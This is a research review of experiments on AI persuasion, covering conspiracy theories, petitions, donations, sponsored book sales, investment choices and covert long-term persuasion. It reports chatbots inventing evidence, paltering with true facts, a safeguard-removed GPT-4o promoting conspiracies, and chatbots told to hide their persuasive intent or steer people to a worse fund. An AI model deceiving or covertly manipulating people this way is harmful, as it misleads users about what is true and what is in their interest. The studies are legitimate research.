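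The comparison uses only 13 conditions, and persuaders who make more claims usually make a larger number of accurate claims. Much of the gap could have come from one or two models that were both persuasive and unreliable, or from systematic errors by the fact-checker, such as rating obscure but true claims as false. The result also conflicts with Study 3 of the 707-issue study, where accurate claims were associated with more persuasion and inaccurate ones were not. Grok-3 may partly explain this conflict, because it made many inaccurate claims and was less persuasive than the other leading models, possibly for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

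People who fail to detect false claims may be weighing every claim closely or just noticing how many there are, so these results do not show that people ignore what the claims say. A careful listener who believes that night buses cut drink-driving arrests by 40 percent should be more impressed than one who hears the true figure of 12 percent, and nothing in the wording of the false claim shows that it is false.

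### Arguing for conspiracy theories

A clearer test has the same model argue for true and false conclusions, with and without permission to invent evidence. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports three experiments of this kind, with 2,724 Americans in total, and a later one with newer models. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. GPT-4o was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

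The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had largely removed, and the second used the standard version. The prompt in both experiments allowed the model to invent evidence. The third experiment also used the standard version, but the prompt instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Experiment | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Average accuracy of claims, for / against (0–100) |
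|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 / 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 / 89 |
| Standard, accurate claims only | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 / 91 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, although its claims were less accurate when it spread them. In the first experiment, people rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5), and said that it told them more they hadn't heard before. Debunking had an advantage only in producing large changes of mind. It shifted 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 8% when the AI argued for the theory.

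Holding the model to accurate claims reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.8 but left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the model changing sides. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really do so. It often began by endorsing the theory and ended up arguing against it as it presented the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. For the average to be +4.8, the other 85% must have raised belief by

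(4.8 + 0.15 × 14.4) / 0.85 = 8.2

or about 8 points. The model therefore kept roughly two thirds of its persuasive effect when it stuck to the task. (An early version of the paper calls this a 67% reduction, but its averages imply that about 67% of the effect remained.) These may also have been the theories with the most evidence in their favour, which would make 8 points an overestimate for conspiracy theories in general.

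The comparison between the second and third experiments is less secure than the ones within each experiment, because people weren't randomly assigned between the two. The third experiment also wasn't preregistered separately, and its participants were about 11 years younger on average. But if they had simply been harder to persuade, debunking should have become less effective too.

The results are hard to explain if people respond only to volume. GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words per conversation in both the second and third experiments, yet the version limited to accurate claims was less persuasive. The version without safeguards wrote only about 820 words and promoted conspiracy theories at least as well as the standard one. The content seems to have mattered, and true facts that support a dubious theory are usually less impressive than invented ones. The instruction to make only accurate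 claims may also have made the model sound more hesitant, which would make it less persuasive even if nobody weighed its evidence.

Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. The researchers attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a chatbot could say that drink-driving arrests fell by 12 percent during the night-bus trial, but leave out that they fell by 15 percent in neighbouring towns without night buses.

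Afterwards, the researchers told everyone in these groups that the AI might have misled them, and a new conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This drop could have two explanations. People may have relied on the evidence and given it up when they learned it was false. They may also have followed whichever source last gave them a lot of information, because the correction was another long conversation full of facts, this time with a warning about the previous one.

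### Whether volume is content or technique

By the definitions used for these experiments, the volume of claims is both content and technique. Each claim is content, whether or not it is true. The instruction "give as many facts as you can" is a technique, because a campaign can give it to a chatbot that argues for night buses or to one that argues against them. On this view, the success of the information prompt shows that one technique, loading a conversation with claims, works better than others such as storytelling. Unlike those other techniques, it cannot be used without supplying content.

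People who see this kind of persuasion as informing can point out that hardly anyone checks facts. A patient who accepts a doctor's account of a drug trial hasn't read the trial, but we would still say the doctor informed them. Listeners have to judge a case by what they hear, and the experiments suggest that what they hear makes a difference. Even responding to the number of facts can be reasonable. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that cues and arguments persuade through the same process, in which people treat both as evidence for a conclusion. If good cases usually have more facts behind them, the number of facts is evidence that a case is good.

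How good that evidence is depends on who is arguing. Suppose a person with a strong case can produce 20 facts 80% of the time, and a person with a weak case can do so 20% of the time. A listener who starts out thinking that the case is equally likely to be strong or weak should raise the probability that it is strong to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

Suppose an AI can produce 20 facts 95% of the time for either kind of case. By the same calculation, the probability stays at 50%, because the AI is equally likely to produce the facts either way. A rule that works well with people, who have to find their facts, could mislead the same listener when an AI supplies them. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI argued roughly as well in one direction as in the other when it could invent evidence, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

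Having many claims can also make it harder for people to judge each one. In a nine-minute conversation with 28 claims, a reader has less than 20 seconds per claim, including the time to write replies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have given people less chance to think of counterarguments than human persuaders' shorter, slower messages did, and that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters most. According to Petty and Cacioppo's theory, opinions formed with so little scrutiny should fade quickly, but a follow-up didn't find that the AI's effects faded faster than those of human persuaders.

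The strongest reason for caution is that listeners behave much the same whether they are being informed or misled. Someone who accepts 28 claims without checking them ends up better informed only if the source is reliable. In the 2026 study, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if audiences can't filter out false claims, the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the models.

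Checking each claim isn't enough to show whether a conversation informed anyone, because the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories with accurate claims scored 90 out of 100. A better measure would also cover what the chatbot left out. Researchers could list the main facts on both sides of an issue in advance and test people on all of them after the conversation. A chatbot that informs people should improve their answers about facts that count against its position, or at least not make them worse.

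## Actions, purchases and lasting effects

Most of the evidence that information drives AI persuasion comes from attitudes people reported minutes after a conversation. Campaigns and companies usually want something else, such as a signature, a donation, a sale or an opinion that lasts until election day. Facts seem to matter less for some of these outcomes, and most of the effect on attitudes fades within months.

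### Signing real petitions

The petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues had 14,779 UK participants in two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026. People in the treatment groups talked with a leading commercial model, which tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform or pig farming. Conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling, and then had the same chance to sign.

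The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, the researchers compared a prompt that asked for facts about the issue with prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. In the second, they compared it with seven other strategies.

| Outcome | Issue-information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the petition, first experiment (standard deviations) | +0.20 | +0.07 |
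| Signing, first experiment (pp) | +12 | +13 |
| Signing, second experiment (pp) | +16 | +20 |

Facts about the issue were nearly three times as effective as the random prompts at increasing support, but no better at getting signatures. In the second experiment, the information prompt was again among the best of the eight at changing attitudes, but it was the worst at getting signatures.

The researchers also asked people how much they had learned and compared the average answer in each condition with that condition's persuasive effects. The intervals below are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the number of conditions alone.

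| Correlation between | First experiment (15 conditions) | Second experiment (8 strategies) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and effect on support | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Learning and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.62 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |

In the first experiment, learning was clearly more strongly correlated with support than with signing. The second experiment is less conclusive because it compared only eight strategies, so a correlation of 0.5 would be consistent with the results for both support and signing. People who were convinced may also have rated their learning more highly, which could explain part of the difference.

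A correlation with signing can also be close to zero because signing hardly varied. Each condition in the first experiment had about 430 people, so the estimate of each condition's effect on signing has a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points. If the true effects differed by less than that, random error would obscure most of any relationship with learning. The comparisons between prompts are stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the prompts at random and each comparison used far more people.

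### Eight ways to get a signature

The strategies in the second experiment came from research on getting people to act, so most differ from the ones in the 707-issue study.

| Strategy | What the prompt asked for | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Use any of the other seven | +23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Get agreement to small statements, then to a pledge | +20.6 |
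| Emotional activation | Use vivid images and a sense of injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact information | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give new facts and expert findings about the issue | +16.2 |

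The strategies differed by more than chance would explain (p = .002), but even the least effective produced about two thirds of the effect of the most effective. Effects on attitudes, measured as support, varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to using AI to change behaviour may be getting people to have the conversation, rather than finding the right technique.

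The results may also be similar because, in all eight conversations, people spent seven minutes on the petition with an AI instructed to persuade them to sign. The control group's AI talked about something unrelated, so being asked to sign, or spending that time on the petition, might account for much of the increase whatever the AI said. An extra arm in which the AI neutrally described the petition and asked once for a signature would show how much persuasion added.

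Information may still affect behaviour. The issue-information prompt raised signing by 16 points, and every arm of the experiment included facts. People may also need different facts when deciding whether to sign than when deciding what to think. For example, someone who already wants all-night buses gains little from hearing that the trial carried 1,100 passengers a night. They might be more interested to learn that the council must debate any petition with 5,000 signatures and that this one has 4,900.

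### Persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing persuasion from mobilization. In an exploratory analysis, effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who didn't already support the petition, while effects on behaviour were concentrated among those who did. A further check suggested that the difference was not simply due to supporters having little room to move up the attitude scale.

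Suppose a chatbot talks with two people about a petition for all-night buses. One rates the policy 20 out of 100, hears some good evidence and moves to 35, but is still opposed and doesn't sign. The other starts at 90 and stays there, but signs because the chatbot asks them to do it now. The average rating rises by 7.5 points, but the person whose rating rose isn't the one who signed. Better evidence might raise the first person's rating further without gaining another signature.

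Over a longer period, the two effects could depend on each other. If evidence turns opponents into supporters, a later campaign will have more people to mobilize. An experiment that measures both outcomes in one sitting can't detect this, so it may understate what information contributes to behaviour.

### Donating to charity

In their comparison of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a donation experiment. People talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

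Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points (95% CI 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). The share of people who donated anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors also gave more on average. Since nobody could give more than £1, the extra donors can account for at most about 6 points of the AI's 14.7-point lead, so most of the lead must have come from larger gifts.

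The AI's success could be due to information, technique or both. A statement such as "your pound pays for three school meals" is information, because someone could check it. But describing a donation as meals for particular children is also a framing technique, which a charity could use with different figures. The AI may also have asked more directly, answered doubts more fully or written more than the canvassers did.

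All the AI conversations used the same prompt, and the AI's lead over the canvassers reflects every difference between them, so we can't separate these explanations. People's ratings of the conversations don't let us separate them either. The AI was prompted to explain a donation's impact, but its largest leads were on helping people plan their donation (15.0 points on a 100-point scale) and building commitment (12.6), ahead of explaining impact (10.3). The AI may have used techniques it wasn't told to use, or people who were convinced may have rated everything highly.

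A better test would use four versions of the AI, with impact facts, a step-by-step request for commitment, both, or neither. The published confidence interval implies a residual standard deviation of about 40 points. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference between two versions would take about 1,000 people in each.

### Choosing a product

Salvi and colleagues studied purchases by having 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly designated one in five of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Detection accuracy is an average across participants. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

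| Shopping method | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with their original descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7 | 9.5 |

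A chatbot with no instruction to persuade made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books, but telling it to persuade raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points. Both chatbots drew on the same catalogue, so the difference came from which information the persuasive one presented and how it presented it. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than those of other books, and sounded more confident but less analytical.

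The less analytical language doesn't fit the usual view that AI persuades through evidence. But longer descriptions can contain more information, and an unenthusiastic description of a rival book can omit reasons to choose it. Researchers can't tell from the study's mediation analysis which of these mattered. They could instead give every book the same number of facts and vary only how enthusiastically the chatbot presents them.

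This effect isn't comparable with a 10-point change on an attitude scale. Someone choosing among several novels may like them almost equally, so a slight preference can decide the choice. People have also usually thought less about which unfamiliar novel to read than about immigration, and a poor choice of novel does them little harm.

Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. With about 400 people per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than 9 percentage points. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each group with a persuasive chatbot, and by 1.2 points in the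 search group. About one in seven people who had kept a book recommended by a persuasive chatbot gave it up.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether AI can also steer people towards a clearly worse investment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, meaning that no sensible investor would prefer the other fund (as when two funds are identical except that one charges more). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered the better fund's share by almost 30 points.

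A full and accurate comparison could not have favoured the worse fund, so the chatbot's success in promoting it had to come from false claims, a misleading selection of true ones, or persuasive technique. The result shows that AI can be very persuasive without helping people understand their options better, but it does not show whether content or technique was responsible.

### Acting without learning more

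People can also change what they do without changing what they know. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 using a factorial design. Some people learned the actual rate of past inflation, some talked with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances, some did both, and a control group did neither. Most of those who talked with the AI asked about their household budgets, and it generally advised them to cut back.

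The advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same. Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that households may know what will happen to prices without knowing what to do about it. The AI advised people rather than arguing for an assigned position, so the study doesn't directly test persuasion. But it offers one explanation for the petition results, since more facts about a problem may not help someone who is unsure how to respond.

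Beliefs and actions also diverged when people wrote about conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the study in which GPT-4o argued for and against such theories. Participants wrote mock social media posts. Arguments in both directions changed what people believed, but only the debunking conversations made much difference to their posts. Perhaps people hesitate to repeat a dubious claim in public even after they come to find it more plausible. A study that measured only belief would therefore overestimate how far the AI's false claims would spread.

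### How long the effects last

Several studies have recontacted participants to see whether their attitudes stayed changed. In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In an American experiment in Walter (2025), *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, an AI reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, and the effects also persisted for a month.

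The longest follow-up comes from the comparison of AI and human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments, about 69% of the original participants, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Immediate effect (pp) | Effect at follow-up (pp, 95% CI) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
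| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The AI's effect was small by then, but larger than it would have been if it had faded at a constant rate. If 42% of the effect remained after each month, just over 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. This suggests that much of the change fades within weeks and a small part lasts far longer, though the two studies used different models and issues.

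The researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers about four and a half months after the donation experiment, when participants received another £1 and decided again how much to give to Save the Children. This may not matter to a campaign that wants a one-off donation or signature, but it would matter much more to a charity that relies on monthly gifts.

### What persistence reveals about the mechanism

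Lasting effects help rule out some explanations. A person who changed their answer only to please the researchers would have little reason to give the same answer months later. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that careless answers can't easily explain a lasting difference either.

It is much harder to infer from a lasting change in attitude that people weighed the facts. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that careful thought produces more durable attitudes, but how long a change lasts also depends on other things, such as whether people hear the opposing case, talk to friends who disagree or forget about the issue. Someone could forget every figure about the night buses and still remember deciding that they were worth the money. Another person could weigh the evidence carefully and change their mind again after reading about the cost.

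The comparison between AI and humans doesn't resolve this. A larger share of the AI's effect lasted, but the interval for humans extends to 1.9 pp, about a quarter of their immediate effect, so the shares could easily be the same. Even a clear difference would not isolate the effect of information, because the AI also wrote more and replied faster.

Effects on confidence may last too. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's existing views. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that the AI could strengthen those views. Supportive conversations should have increased confidence if new evidence simply added to the case for a belief, but people may already have known the arguments for their own side, or been too confident to become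 much more so.

Researchers could test whether facts produce more lasting change by randomly assigning people to a fact-heavy chatbot or a storytelling one with similar immediate effects. Months later, they could measure attitudes again and check which facts people remembered. If the fact-heavy chatbot's effect lasted longer, that would support the idea that its content made a lasting difference. The study would have to be large, because the remaining effects are small. With a residual standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 1 pp difference at follow-up would take about 6,300 returning participants in each group.

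### Covert and open persuasion

In most of these experiments, the AI hides its goal but talks about little except the issue. A chatbot that people use every day could slip arguments into conversations about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people, who each used a specially built chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

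The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of AI, because people can avoid an openly persuasive chatbot.

This large gap is more likely due to the amount of argument than to openness itself, since disclosing the chatbot's position and methods roughly halved its effect in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. A covert chatbot has to wait for the topic to come up and can't say much without revealing its intent, while an openly persuasive one can present evidence throughout the conversation. The bookshop chatbot also became less persuasive when it had to hide its intent.

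Fading could explain part of the gap, because people heard some of the covert arguments weeks before the final survey. If the covert chatbot produced an equal shift each week, and each shift faded to 40% of its original size after a month, about half of the total would remain after eight weeks. The open conversation had more than ten times the effect, so fading alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

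Counting the claims in both kinds of conversation would show how much of the gap could be due to differences in the amount of argument. An experiment could then give people the same arguments either in one conversation about the policy or spread over eight weeks of ordinary use. Telling some people in each group about the chatbot's aim would separate the effect of hiding persuasion from the effect of spreading it out.
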